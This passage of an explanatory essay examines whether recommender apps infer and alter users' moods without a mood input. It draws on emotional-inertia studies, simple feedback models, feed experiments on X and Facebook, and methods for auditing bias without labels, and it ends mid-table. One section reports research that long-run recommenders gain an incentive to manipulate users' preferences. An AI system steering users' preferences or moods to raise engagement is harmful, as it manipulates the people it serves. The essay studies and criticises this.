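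The system's balanced accuracy rose from 0.65 without the diary entry for that moment to 0.74 with it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on yes cases and the accuracy on no cases, so guessing gives 0.5. When the system predicted whether the person was available for a supportive exercise, the diary entry raised accuracy only from 0.71 to 0.72. Written words seem to reveal something about feelings that movement and screen use do not. The app has no diary, but it does have a search box, and a search for "how to get over a breakup" is much like a short diary entry.

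The result is only indirect evidence about moods, because people can be sad without wanting to do anything about it. The test cases also all come from moments when participants filled in the diary. The researchers note that in some groups, people's feelings predict whether they skip the next prompt, so accuracy could differ at the skipped moments.

### How long a mood lasts

Evidence about an earlier mood is useful now only if some of that mood remains. Psychologists call this persistence "emotional inertia" and usually measure it as an autocorrelation, the correlation between a person's mood at one moment and at the next. A value of 0 means the earlier mood does not help predict the later one, and a value near 1 means the mood has hardly changed.

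*What happens at night?* (Lücke, Scott and colleagues, 2025) estimated inertia separately for daytime and overnight gaps between reports. In that study, 254 adults living in the Bronx answered five prompts a day for up to 42 days. Schneider and colleagues compared reports about two hours apart with the same people's once-a-day diaries. Of two smaller studies, *Daily emotional inertia and long-term subjective well-being among people living with HIV* (Rzeszutek, Gruszczyńska and Firląg-Burkacka, 2021) collected evening reports on five consecutive days, and *Overnight negative emotion inertia is moderated by evening cortisol levels* (Seizer, Takano and Löchner, 2026) followed 26 women with young children for two weeks.

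| Study | Gap between reports | Negative mood | Positive mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lücke and colleagues, 254 people | 2.6 hours, same day | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Lücke and colleagues, same people | 13.7 hours, overnight | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Schneider and colleagues, 90 people | 2.1 hours, same day | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Schneider and colleagues, same people | 24 hours | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Rzeszutek and colleagues, 131 people | 24 hours | 0.44 | 0.38 |
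| Seizer and colleagues, 26 people | About 14 hours, overnight | 0.03 | −0.02 |

Squaring an autocorrelation gives the approximate share of the variance in the later mood that the earlier one explains. By this measure, a report from 2.6 hours ago explains about 8% of the fluctuation in negative mood and 13% of the fluctuation in positive mood. Even the old slider, set at half past six, would therefore have been a poor guide to how someone felt at nine. (These figures may be somewhat low. Careless answers weaken the correlation between reports, and the model that Lücke and colleagues used allows each day its own average level, which probably absorbs some of the persistence.)

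The simplest model of inertia is exponential decay, in which the autocorrelation shrinks by the same factor over each equal stretch of time. If it is 0.28 after 2.6 hours, it is $0.28^2$, or about 0.08, after 5.2 hours. The average overnight gap was 5.3 times as long as the daytime gap, so decay at the daytime rate would leave only $0.28^{5.3}$, or about 0.001, but the measured value was 0.19. Lücke and colleagues also considered whether moods pause while people are in bed, but that would leave only about 0.05. They conclude that inertia works differently at night.

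Another possibility is that a mood has a fast part, which fades within hours, and a slow part, which lasts for days. The daily studies suggest this, since their carry-over figures are almost as high as those for two-hour gaps. Schneider and colleagues asked people each evening about the whole day, which averages out brief ups and downs and could make successive reports more alike. But Rzeszutek and colleagues asked participants how they felt at that moment, and the carry-over was at least as strong. Five days is a short series, though, so the exact values are uncertain.

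Seizer and colleagues found no significant overnight carry-over of mood, and they describe earlier results as mixed. Their sample was small, and they suggest that the irregular sleep of new parents may have affected the result. The much larger study by Lücke and colleagues deserves more weight, but even in that study, evening mood explains only about 4% of the variance in the next morning's mood.

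Inertia also depends on what is going on in someone's life. Lücke and colleagues found that negative moods persisted more strongly when people had been dwelling on their worries or when something stressful had happened between two reports. A low mood that comes with brooding may therefore remain detectable for longer.

### Old signals and new ones

A simple model shows how a mood's persistence limits what an app can infer from a long record of behaviour. Suppose a mood has variance 1 and each signal, such as one minute of scrolling, equals the mood plus noise of variance 9. One signal then explains $1/(1+9)$, or 10%, of the variance in mood.

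Let $R_n$ be the share explained after $n$ signals, and let $\varphi$ be the autocorrelation of the mood from one signal to the next. If everything is jointly normal and the noise in each signal is independent of the rest, the best possible estimate satisfies

$$\frac{1}{1-R_n} \;=\; \frac{1}{1-\varphi^2 R_{n-1}} + \frac{1}{9}, \qquad R_0 = 0.$$

This is the variance part of the Kalman filter, a standard method for using noisy readings to track something that changes. As the mood drifts between signals, the correlation between the old estimate and the current mood is multiplied by $\varphi$, so the share of the mood's variance that the estimate explains falls from $R_{n-1}$ to $\varphi^2 R_{n-1}$. The precision of an estimate is one divided by the variance it leaves unexplained. Independent pieces of evidence add their precisions, so a new signal with noise variance 9 adds $1/9$.

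A stable label has $\varphi = 1$, so old signals remain as informative as new ones. Each signal adds another $1/9$, which gives $R_n = n/(n+9)$. Nine signals explain half of the variance and 81 explain 90%, which is why a long browsing history can reveal a person's gender.

With $\varphi = 0.5$, the drift between two signals removes three quarters of the share explained so far. The total soon stops growing:

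| Number of signals | Stable label | Mood with autocorrelation 0.5 between signals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 18% | 12.0% |
| 3 | 25% | 12.4% |
| 9 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 81 | 90% | 12.5% |

Setting $R_n = R_{n-1}$ in the equation gives a limit of about 12.5%. At that point, each new signal only replaces what the drift has removed. An endless history is hardly more informative than the most recent signal, and buying ten more years of records would not help a company estimate tonight's fluctuation.

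More frequent signals improve the app's estimate of the mood. Suppose the mood's autocorrelation is 0.5 over an hour, but the app receives a signal every minute. The autocorrelation over one minute is $0.5^{1/60}$, or about 0.99, so the mood barely changes between signals. The share explained settles at about 64%, because the app collects dozens of signals while the mood is roughly the same, even though each signal is as noisy as before. In the best estimate, a signal from 13 minutes ago counts half as much as the latest one.

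When the user closes the app, its estimate of her mood starts to become less accurate. Each hour without signals multiplies the share of variance explained by $0.5^2$, or one quarter, so it falls from 64% to 16% after one hour and to 1% after three. The estimate recovers quickly when she returns. Even if the app has no information left about her current fluctuation, ten minutes of new signals explain 49% of the variance, and 20 minutes explain 59%.

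The hourly value of 0.5 is an illustration. With exponential decay, the 0.28 that Lücke and colleagues found for negative moods over 2.6 hours corresponds to 0.61 per hour. At that rate, the live log would explain 69%, falling to 26% after one hour and 4% after three. This assumes the same decay from minute to minute, which reports 2.6 hours apart can't confirm. Any part of the mood that changes slowly would last longer than these figures suggest.

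Assuming that the noise is independent is a more serious simplification, because it makes all the percentages for repeated signals too high. Someone who scrolls slowly because she is holding a baby will probably do so for the whole session, so the app gets the same error every minute. Suppose that 3 of the 9 units of noise variance come from causes like this, which last all session, and that the mood hardly changes in that time. Averaging more signals can remove the other 6 units but not these 3, so however many signals the app collects, they explain at most $1/(1+3)$, or 25%, of the variance in mood.

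The real figure may be even lower, judging by the Korean phone data. The inputs in that data included summaries of the last 15 and 30 minutes and of the current and previous day, yet they explained only about 5% of the variance in valence. The model with independent noise and an hourly autocorrelation of 0.5 would give 5% only if each minute explained about 0.13% of the variance instead of 10%. The 64% is therefore better treated as an example of how frequent signals accumulate than as a forecast for a real app.

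Even so, the calculation shows that deleting old logs would make a user's usual mood harder to recover, as it would a group label. It would do much less to hide tonight's fluctuation, which the app estimates mainly from tonight's signals. Old logs still help with that estimate because they show how fast the user normally scrolls, and slow scrolling is a sign of a low mood only in somebody who usually scrolls faster.

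The app could also delay its inputs. If it ranked videos using only behaviour at least three hours old, it could keep the purchase history it needs to run a shop while losing nearly all evidence of a mood that fades within hours. It would still have the time of day, and evidence of the user's usual mood and of any mood that lasts for days. The same delay would not help a bank withhold race, because a postcode from three hours ago reveals as much about race as a current one.

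## Recommenders that change the moods they respond to

An app decides what its user sees, and what she sees can improve or worsen her mood. The calculations so far have left this out by assuming that a mood drifts by itself while the app collects evidence about it. This effect has no counterpart in the standard argument against fairness through unawareness, because a bank's decisions do not change an applicant's race. An app can prolong the mood it responds to. It can also improve or worsen moods without any information about them, and deleting inputs does not prevent that.

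### The loop, step by step

Suppose a user opens the app in a low mood and lingers on a sad video. The model has learned that people who linger on one sad video tend to watch another, so it ranks another sad video next. That video makes her slightly sadder, and she lingers on it too. Her mood and the recommendations influence each other through her behaviour, without the model needing a mood field.

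Retraining creates a slower feedback loop. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, define a feedback loop as a process in which people's choices supply a recommender's training data and its recommendations influence their later choices. Whenever the app's owner retrains the model, it learns from data on evenings that an earlier version of the feed helped shape.

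A small model shows what the fast loop does. Let $m_t$ be the fluctuation in a user's mood at step $t$, in units of its normal standard deviation. Let $r_t$ be the emotional tone of what the app shows, positive for cheerful content and negative for gloomy content. Suppose that

$$m_{t+1} = 0.5\,m_t + 0.2\,r_t + e_t,$$

where the shock $e_t$ stands for everything else that happens to the user. The numbers are only illustrations. If the app always shows neutral content, $r_t$ is 0 and half of any mood carries over to the next step. If the content mirrors the mood, $r_t = m_t$ and the equation becomes

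$$m_{t+1} = 0.7\,m_t + e_t.$$

Persistence has risen from 0.5 to 0.7. The time a mood takes to fade by half rises from 1 step to $\ln 0.5 / \ln 0.7$, or about 1.9 steps. After five steps, 17% of a low mood remains instead of 3%. Moods also swing further from the average, because more of each shock remains when the next one arrives.

Hasan and Bunescu give the examples of people who choose relaxing music after a stressful day or an upbeat film to improve their mood. A recommender that learned from these choices might show content that opposes a user's mood instead of mirroring it, which would shorten the mood.

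| What the app shows | Persistence | Half-life in steps | Size of mood swings (neutral = 1) | Average mood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral content | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Content that mirrors the mood | 0.7 | 1.9 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Content that opposes the mood | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.91 | 0 |
| The same gloomy content for everybody ($r_t = -1$) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.00 | −0.4 |

A mood that lasts longer is easier to infer because older evidence stays useful. With one noisy signal per step, the best estimate in the previous section explained about 12.5% of the variance in a mood with a persistence of 0.5. Suppose the feed mirrors the mood, which makes it last longer, while the shocks and noise stay the same. The best estimate for an advertiser who receives the same signals but cannot see the feed then explains about 22% of the variance.

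Without the slider, the app can't mirror the mood perfectly, but it can mirror its best estimate. The one-step persistence then rises only from 0.5 to about 0.53, so deleting the mood field greatly weakens this loop as long as the proxies are poor. Even so, the app's estimate now explains about 17% of the variance instead of 12.5%, because part of tonight's mood is now a result of the videos, and the app has a list of the videos it showed. That list is an unusual proxy because it records some of the mood's causes.

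### A feed with no personal inputs

The company could go further and remove every personal input, so that everybody sees the same videos in the same order. The leakage share would then be zero, since the feed could not respond to anybody's mood. But the feed would still have an emotional tone. If that tone is always gloomy, as in the last row of the table, moods fade as fast as before, but the average mood settles 0.4 standard deviations below where it was.

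A feed can become gloomy without anyone intending it. Companies often compare two versions of a feed by giving each to a random half of their users and keeping the one with more viewing time. Suppose users watch for 30 minutes per session when their mood is average, and for five minutes longer for every standard deviation their mood is below average. Suppose also that one version is gloomier and users like it slightly less, which shortens sessions by one minute. In the long run, the gloomy feed lowers moods by 0.4 standard deviations, which adds two minutes. Its sessions then average 31 minutes, compared with 30 for the other version, so the company adopts it.

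Neither feed has an input that could carry information about a user's mood, and nobody at the company has looked at users' moods. Moods still affect which feed the company chooses, because they affect the viewing time it uses to compare them. Fairness through unawareness restricts a model's inputs, so it can't prevent this. The three-hour delay from the previous section wouldn't prevent it either, because a delay weakens mirroring but has no effect on a feed that ignores the user's behaviour.

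The example assumes that people watch more when they feel low. If they watched more when they felt good, the same procedure would select cheerful videos. Fewer people would complain, but the company would still be choosing its users' moods by their effect on viewing time.

### The next click and the long run

The result of the company's test depends on how long it lasts. Treat each session as one step of the model, and start both groups of users at an average mood:

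| Session | Average mood with the gloomy feed | Minutes with the gloomy feed | Minutes with the neutral feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 29 | 30 |
| 2 | −0.20 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | −0.30 | 30.5 | 30 |
| 4 | −0.35 | 30.75 | 30 |
| Long run | −0.40 | 31 | 30 |

In the first session, the gloomy feed gets less viewing time than the neutral feed because users like it less and it has not yet affected their moods. Its total viewing time overtakes the neutral feed's only in the fourth session. A company therefore keeps the neutral feed if it looks only at the first session, but adopts the gloomy one if it waits for a month.

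The same difference exists between ways of training a recommender. A myopic recommender tries to get the next click. Others maximise engagement over weeks or months, usually through reinforcement learning, which credits a system with the later results of its actions. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue that long-run training creates an incentive to manipulate users. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content exists for them, so a system can raise its score by moving users towards those preferences, which researchers also call user tampering.

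Carroll and colleagues propose estimating these changes before a company deploys a new recommender. They train a model on records of what earlier recommenders showed and what users chose, then use it to simulate how preferences would develop under the new one. They compare the result with a baseline that they consider fairly safe, such as the preferences users would have developed if the recommendations had been random. Their measure of the difference is

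$$D = \sum_t E\big[x_t^{\top}u_t - x_t^{\top}u_t^{\text{safe}}\big].$$

Here $x_t$ describes the item a user picks at time $t$ under the new recommender, $u_t$ her preferences then, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ the preferences she would have had under the baseline. The product of an item and a set of preferences is her engagement with that item under those preferences. A large $D$ means that she engages with what the recommender led her to pick, but would have engaged with it much less with her baseline preferences.

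Carroll and colleagues tested recommenders on simulated users. The long-run recommender, which used reinforcement learning, drove users' preferences towards a single point, and the myopic recommender did the same to a lesser degree. By the researchers' measure, the long-run recommender was 35% worse than the myopic one, which was 40% worse than a recommender trained with a penalty for shifting preferences. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet measured how much manipulation of this kind occurs in practice.

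Applying the method to moods would be harder. It infers preferences from choices by assuming a rule for how people choose. Moods are harder to detect, judging by the Korean phone data. A random feed is also a doubtful baseline for moods, because random videos have an emotional tone too.

Myopic training removes the incentive to change users, but a myopic recommender can still change them. In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) analyse an algorithm built on the assumption that preferences never change, in a model where users' preferences drift towards whatever it recommends. The more the algorithm exploits what it has already learned instead of trying other items, the more it can polarise users, even though it has no representation of its own influence. The app could likewise prolong low moods by correctly predicting that a user will click on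 another sad video and showing it. If the company chooses between myopic models by their viewing time over a month, it reintroduces the long-run incentive to change users.

Machine learning researchers call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the thing it predicts. Suppose the app's model learned from a period of neutral content that half of a low mood carries over to the next step. Once the feed starts to mirror moods, the forecast is wrong, because 70% now carries over. Retraining the model on the new records makes its forecasts accurate again, but only because the feed keeps mirroring moods. The company cannot conclude from them that low moods would last as long without the app. This limitation is also a problem for counterfactual definitions of fairness.

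Repeated retraining can settle at a point where every forecast comes true. The feed at that point may not be the best one for users, or even for the company, because each round fits the latest records without comparing them with the records a different feed would have produced.

### When people choose their own pages

Researchers can test the two parts of the loop separately, by asking whether mood affects content and whether content affects mood. Kelly and Sharot (2024), in *Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health*, tested both in four studies with 1,145 participants. In the first study, 287 people browsed the web for 20 minutes a day on five days. In the second, 447 browsed for 30 minutes on one day. Participants submitted their browsing histories, and a program measured how much negative language each page contained. In the first study, 164 participants also rated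 their mood before and after browsing, as did 400 in the second.

People in worse moods went on to browse more negative pages, and those who did felt worse afterwards, even after adjusting for their earlier mood. Both associations were weak. The table gives the difference in the outcome, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation difference in the predictor.

| Link | Study 1 | Study 2 |
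|---|---|---|
| Lower mood before browsing, more negative pages | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| More negative pages, lower mood afterwards | 0.04 | 0.09 |

In the second study, mood explained about 1% of the variance in how negative the pages were. The emotional tone of what someone browses is therefore a poor proxy for their mood when an app has no other information.

These figures can replace the invented numbers in the model. Even the larger estimate of the second link, 0.09, is less than half of the 0.2 the model assumed. With that value, a feed that mirrored moods perfectly would raise persistence from 0.5 to 0.59, and the half-life from 1 step to 1.3. But the pages people chose for themselves in these studies matched their moods only weakly, so multiplying the two links gives an increase in persistence of less than 0.01. If the estimates are right, ordinary browsing hardly prolongs a mood, and a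 recommender would need to follow moods much more closely than people do to make much difference.

The estimates could be too low because the program counted words without considering their context and missed images and videos. They could also be too high, because they are correlations, and something else, such as bad news from a relative, may have both lowered people's moods and determined what they read.

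Kelly and Sharot dealt with that problem in their third study by assigning 55 people to read two very negative pages and 47 people to read two neutral ones. The first group felt worse afterwards. After accounting for earlier mood, age and gender, the assigned pages explained about 15% of the remaining variance in mood. This is strong evidence that content affects mood, at least for a few minutes and when the content is extreme. The negative pages were at least 2.5 standard deviations more negative than the average page in the first study.

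Everybody then browsed freely for ten minutes. The people who had read negative pages chose more negative ones, with a difference of 0.44 standard deviations between the groups. Kelly and Sharot conclude that mood and browsing affect each other in both directions. The evidence for the link from mood to content is weaker, because the researchers assigned pages, not moods. Somebody who has just read about a murder may look up the trial out of curiosity, whatever their mood. To rule this out, researchers would need to change people's moods with something unrelated to what they could browse next, such as music.

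The fourth study tested a remedy by labelling search results from "feel better" to "feel worse". The 55 people who saw labels chose fewer negative pages than the 54 who didn't. In a follow-up, all 200 people saw labels, and they felt better after choosing more positive pages. The follow-up had no unlabelled group, so it can't establish that the labels themselves improved anyone's mood.

No recommender controlled what people saw in any of these studies. Kelly and Sharot suggest that algorithms trained on past behaviour might strengthen the loop by promoting similar content, but they did not test this.

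### Experiments on social media feeds

In the best-known early experiment on moods and feeds, published in 2014, researchers at Facebook reduced the number of positive or negative posts in some users' feeds and counted emotional words in what those users then wrote. The emotional tone of the users' posts shifted toward that of their feeds. Carroll and colleagues cite the experiment as an example of altering people's moods for psychology research. But the shifts were very small, and word counts are indirect evidence of feelings, since people may adapt their tone to the posts around them without feeling any different.

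Later experiments asked people how they felt. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users rated how each tweet made them feel, with the two sets mixed together.

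The engagement-based tweets raised users' anger by 0.27 standard deviations, happiness by 0.12, anxiety by 0.12 and sadness by 0.09, according to the researchers' 2023 preprint. For political tweets alone, anger rose by 0.37 standard deviations. The researchers had expected the tweets to raise happiness and lower the other three, because companies test their rankings for how well they keep users, and people might be more likely to return to something pleasant.

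So engagement-based ranking selected tweets that provoked stronger feelings of several kinds, not only misery. A model with a single scale from gloomy to cheerful can't represent this. Users also wanted the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations less than those in the chronological set.

Milli and colleagues then reordered each user's roughly twenty tweets by whether the user wanted to see tweets like them. The ten most wanted tweets made users feel happier and less angry, sad and anxious than the engagement-based set did. This remedy changes the ranking's goal but not its inputs, so it addresses the recommender's effect on mood, which deleting mood data can't prevent. The drawback was that the tweets were less partisan almost entirely because fewer of them came from the user's political opponents.

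The ratings describe reactions to single tweets at one point in time, so they do not show whether anybody's mood changed over an evening. Measurements from a single moment can also mislead. Barlacchi and colleagues simulated recommenders using shopping and music data. When they compared users at the end, those who relied more on recommendations could appear to consume a wider variety of items, even though variety fell over time at any fixed level of reliance. Their simulation does not include moods, but an audit of moods at one moment could miss a trend in the same way.

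In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to change people's real X feeds. The study had 1,256 participants and ran in the summer of 2024. After three days without changes, the extension moved posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic practices further down the feed for one group, and added such posts to the feed for another. The changes lasted a week, and each group had its own control group. Participants occasionally used a slider in the feed to rate how they felt on a scale from 0 to 100.

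| Change in the feed | Anger | Sadness |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | −5.1 | −3.7 |
| More hostile posts | +5.1 | +4.4 |

All four differences were statistically significant, while calm and excitement did not change. The extension collected these ratings but did not use them to change the feed. It used only the posts' text to decide which ones to move down. The experiment is therefore direct evidence that a ranking rule can change people's emotions without receiving them as an input, although X had already personalised the feeds that the extension reordered.

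The effects may have been brief. The sliders appeared close to where the extension had removed or added a post, so they measured reactions within moments. Piccardi and colleagues also surveyed participants after the experiment and found no significant differences in emotions. That survey was less sensitive, because it asked people to recall a week of reading social media and answer on a five-point scale. But the measurements of emotional inertia would also predict that a small push fades quickly if the feed does not repeat it.

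The changes also had no significant effect on time spent, posting or sharing. A company that chose between these feeds based on engagement would have had little reason to prefer the angrier one. This counts against the assumption in the gloomy-feed example that people view more when their mood is lower, although a week may be too short to detect a small effect.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer experiment, which found no significant effect on feelings. During the six months around the 2024 US presidential election, 9,386 people used Facebook, Reddit and X with a browser extension that gave each person either the normal feeds or one of five alternatives. One alternative, for example, moved constructive posts up and insulting or outraged posts down, and another added news from a range of sources. The alternatives did not significantly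 affect an index of well-being, which included questions about feeling cheerful and feeling calm, or answers to a question in the feed about whether the platform made people feel angry, sad or disgusted.

The second of these results is weak evidence against the findings of Piccardi and colleagues. The extension asked only one question a week, picked at random from five, so a participant saw the question about anger roughly once every five weeks. Stray and colleagues point out that few people answered. In the shorter experiment, participants answered more than a dozen emotion surveys in ten days, close to the posts that the extension had changed.

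The well-being result is more informative. The experiment detected an effect of only 0.03 standard deviations on an index of hostility towards political opponents, so it would very probably have detected a shift in well-being as large as the 0.4 in the gloomy-feed model. This suggests that moderate changes to a feed do not change people's usual moods much, even over several months. But the extension worked only on computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. Also, none of the five alternatives came from a search for moods that increase engagement.

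On average, the alternative feeds reduced active use by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. A company that chose feeds to maximize active use would therefore have rejected them on Facebook and Reddit and adopted them on X.

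## Checking for leakage when nobody knows the true mood

An auditor needs records of people's moods to estimate the leakage share, but the app stopped collecting those when it removed the slider. Suppose a consumer group suspects that the app still shows more pressure offers, such as discounts with a countdown timer, to people in a low mood. The group can observe the offers and some of what users do, but not how they feel.

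Bank auditors have a similar problem. US lenders are not allowed to collect applicants' race for credit cards, car loans or student loans, yet they must show that they don't discriminate by race. Researchers have therefore studied how to measure a gap between groups when nobody recorded who belongs to which.

### Guessing the group

The usual approach is to guess people's race from proxies. The best-known method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines a person's surname and address with census figures to calculate how probable each race is. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used it in a car loan case that led to a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank.

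An auditor still has to turn these probabilities into an estimate of the gap. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, analyse two ways of doing so. The thresholded estimator assigns people to a group if their probability of belonging to it exceeds a cut-off, such as 0.8, and leaves out everybody who is below the cut-off for every group. The weighted estimator keeps everybody and splits each person between the groups, so that somebody with a 70% probability of being white counts as 0.7 of a white applicant. If $Y_i$ is 1 when applicant $i$ gets a loan and $Z_i$ stands for the proxies, its estimate of the approval rate in group $u$ is

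$$\hat\mu(u) = \frac{\sum_i P(A_i=u \mid Z_i)\,Y_i}{\sum_i P(A_i=u \mid Z_i)}.$$

Chen and colleagues give a small example of how the thresholded estimator can go wrong. A rich neighbourhood has 70 applicants from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged one, and a poor neighbourhood has the reverse. The bank approves everybody in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one. The true approval rates are 70% for the advantaged group and 30% for the disadvantaged group, a gap of 40 percentage points. With a cut-off of 0.5, the estimator classifies everybody in the rich neighbourhood as advantaged and everybody in the poor one as disadvantaged, so the estimated gap is 100 points. It misclassifies 60 of the 200 people, and every mistake widens the gap because the neighbourhood determines both the guessed group and the loan decision.

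The weighted estimator gives exactly 40 points here, but it has a bias of its own. For a large sample, its error in a group's approval rate is

$$\hat\mu(u)-\mu(u) \;\to\; -\,\frac{E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(\mathbf 1\{A=u\},\,Y \mid Z)\big]}{P(A=u)}.$$

The covariance measures whether members of the group do better or worse than other people with the same proxies. If advantaged applicants get more loans than their disadvantaged neighbours, the weighted estimator misses that part of the gap, so its estimate is too small. If they get fewer, the estimate is too large.

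Chen and colleagues also found the two biases in real data. They used about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 and guessed each applicant's race from the racial make-up of their census tract. The thresholded estimator overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and the weighted estimator understated them. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 made the overstatement worse and increased the share of people left out from 6.5% to 63%.

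### Why more data does not help

A better estimator can't solve the whole problem, because very different gaps can produce the same records. If half of the applicants in a neighbourhood are Black and half of all applicants got a loan, the bank may have approved all the Black applicants and refused everyone else, or done the opposite. The census and the bank's records would look the same in both cases.

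Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, prove that an auditor usually cannot determine the gap between groups if one data set has proxies and decisions, another has proxies and group labels, and individuals cannot be matched across the two. For each value of the proxies, the auditor knows how many people belong to each group and how many got a loan, but not how many people in each group got one. A table with two groups and two decisions has four unknown cells, and the known totals supply only three independent constraints, so one number remains free, and the gap depends on it. Statisticians call such a gap unidentifiable because even an infinite amount of this kind of data would not determine it.

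The gap is identifiable in two exceptional cases. In the first, the proxies predict either the group or the decision perfectly, so no cell remains free. In the second, group and decision are unrelated among people with the same proxies, so the weighted estimator is right. Kallus and colleagues consider the second case unrealistic when the proxies are only a surname and a location. But Chen and colleagues point out that it holds automatically when the proxies include every input to the model that makes the decision, since the decision then can't depend on anything else. A company auditing its own model can arrange this, but it still needs to know how probable each group is given all of those inputs, and censuses don't record inputs such as scrolling speed.

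When neither exception applies, an auditor can report the range of gaps that fit the records. Kallus and colleagues calculated such ranges for 14,903 mortgage applications, using county, income or both as proxies for race. All the ranges contained the true gap, but they were wide, and none ruled out a gap of zero. In a second study, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, genetic data predicted race much better and the ranges were narrow.

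### What would count as the true mood

Researchers could check these methods because US mortgage lenders, unlike other lenders, collect applicants' race. Nobody has comparable data for moods. No census counts how many people feel low at a given hour, and an auditor has no document to check later. The closest thing to a true value is what the person said at the time.

Users' reports of their own moods are scarce, because few people would use a shopping app that asked them how they felt every half hour. Reporting a mood may also change it, since someone who stops to consider how she feels may notice that she is upset, or feel better for having said so.

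It is also unclear what a slider measures. Eronen (2024), in *Causal complexity and psychological measurement*, argues that a valid measure must at least be caused by the thing it measures, as a thermometer reading is caused by temperature. Many psychological concepts are too loosely defined for anyone to establish this. "Impaired concentration", for example, can mean a mind going blank, intrusive thoughts or drifting off topic, and each may affect questionnaire answers differently. A score of 30 on the app's slider could similarly come from sadness, boredom or lack of sleep.

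Eronen calls mood questionnaires "soft measurement", which can be good enough for a particular purpose even though nobody knows exactly what causes the answers. Happiness scores, for instance, are often better than socioeconomic status at predicting whether people change jobs or move house. An auditor could likewise test a narrower claim, such as "people who rate their mood below 40 see more pressure offers". That claim can be true or false whatever the ratings measure, and it would matter to the people who gave them.

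Observing people's faces instead of asking them does not avoid the problem. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed studies of six emotions in adults from many cultures, in children and in people born blind. They found that people smile when happy or scowl when angry more often than chance, but not consistently enough for anyone to diagnose an emotion from a face. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Barrett estimates that people scowl about 25% of the time when angry, and adds that they also scowl when they are not. For example, if someone were angry 5% of the time, and scowled during 25% of that time and 5% of the rest, only about one in five of their scowls would come from anger.

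Other researchers think the evidence for expressions is better than this. Keltner, Tracy and colleagues (2019), replying to a different critique, object to judging the field by the facial expressions of only six emotions. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* used 45,231 videos of people's reactions to identify 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. But *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* found that, of 13 emotions, even actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate consistency.

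Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, combined earlier studies and concluded that emotions and their predicted expressions have no meaningful association. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) argues that the same figures indicate a substantial association, up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology. Both readings can be reasonable. Psychologists usually put that average at a correlation of about 0.2, so this association would be about 0.3, which explains only about a tenth of the variance. That is a respectable result for a theory of emotion, but it is too weak for an audit to treat facial expressions as a record of the true mood.

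Physiological signals have not done much better in daily life. The Korean students in the phone study wore Fitbits, and even the best model was only slightly better than chance at predicting how pleasant they felt. A physiological detector also has to learn from self-reports, so it can't serve as an independent check on them.

### What a detector's errors do to the gap

The consumer group might still use a mood detector in place of the missing labels. Suppose that users are in a low mood on 20% of occasions, and that the app shows pressure offers on 30% of low occasions and 10% of others, a true gap of 20 percentage points. The detector flags 60% of the low occasions (its sensitivity) and leaves 80% of the others unflagged (its specificity). Suppose also that its errors are independent of the offers, so that among occasions with the same true mood, flagged and unflagged ones get offers equally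 often.

Of 1,000 occasions, 200 are low, and the detector flags 120 of them. It also flags 160 of the other 800. The 280 flagged occasions receive $120 \times 0.3 + 160 \times 0.1 = 52$ offers, a rate of 18.6%. The 720 unflagged occasions include 80 low ones and receive $80 \times 0.3 + 640 \times 0.1 = 88$ offers, a rate of 12.2%. The measured gap is about 6 points instead of 20 because both groups contain a mixture of moods.

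An auditor who knew the detector's accuracy could reverse this calculation and recover the 20 points. But a small error in the assumed accuracy would change the result a lot. With the same sensitivity and records, she would calculate a true gap of 47 points if she believed the specificity was 75% instead of 80%, and 14 points if she believed it was 85%. To find the actual specificity, she would have to test the detector against known moods.

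The errors can also inflate the gap. Suppose a different version of the app bases offers only on whether somebody is scrolling slowly late at night, showing them on 40% of those occasions and 5% of all others. The auditor's detector labels exactly those late-night occasions as low mood, so the auditor reports a gap of 35 points. If people scroll this way just as often in good moods as in low ones, the true gap is zero. The auditor has mistaken the app's response to scrolling for a response to mood, much as the thresholded estimator counted a difference between neighbourhoods as one between races.

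A detector that does pick up moods can also inflate the gap. Suppose people scroll slowly late at night on 60% of low occasions and 20% of others, which gives the detector the same accuracy as in the first example. Offers then reach 26% of low occasions and 12% of others. The true gap is 14 points, but the gap measured with the detector is two and a half times as large. An auditor therefore can't tell from a mood detector's accuracy whether it understates or overstates the gap. That depends on whether its mistakes coincide with the offers, which the auditor can't check without the true moods.

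The records from the first example can show how much uncertainty remains. Give the auditor a large labelled sample from elsewhere, so that she knows what share of flagged and unflagged occasions are low, but not which ones. Her estimate still depends on what she assumes:

| Assumption | True gap implied by the same records |
|---|---|
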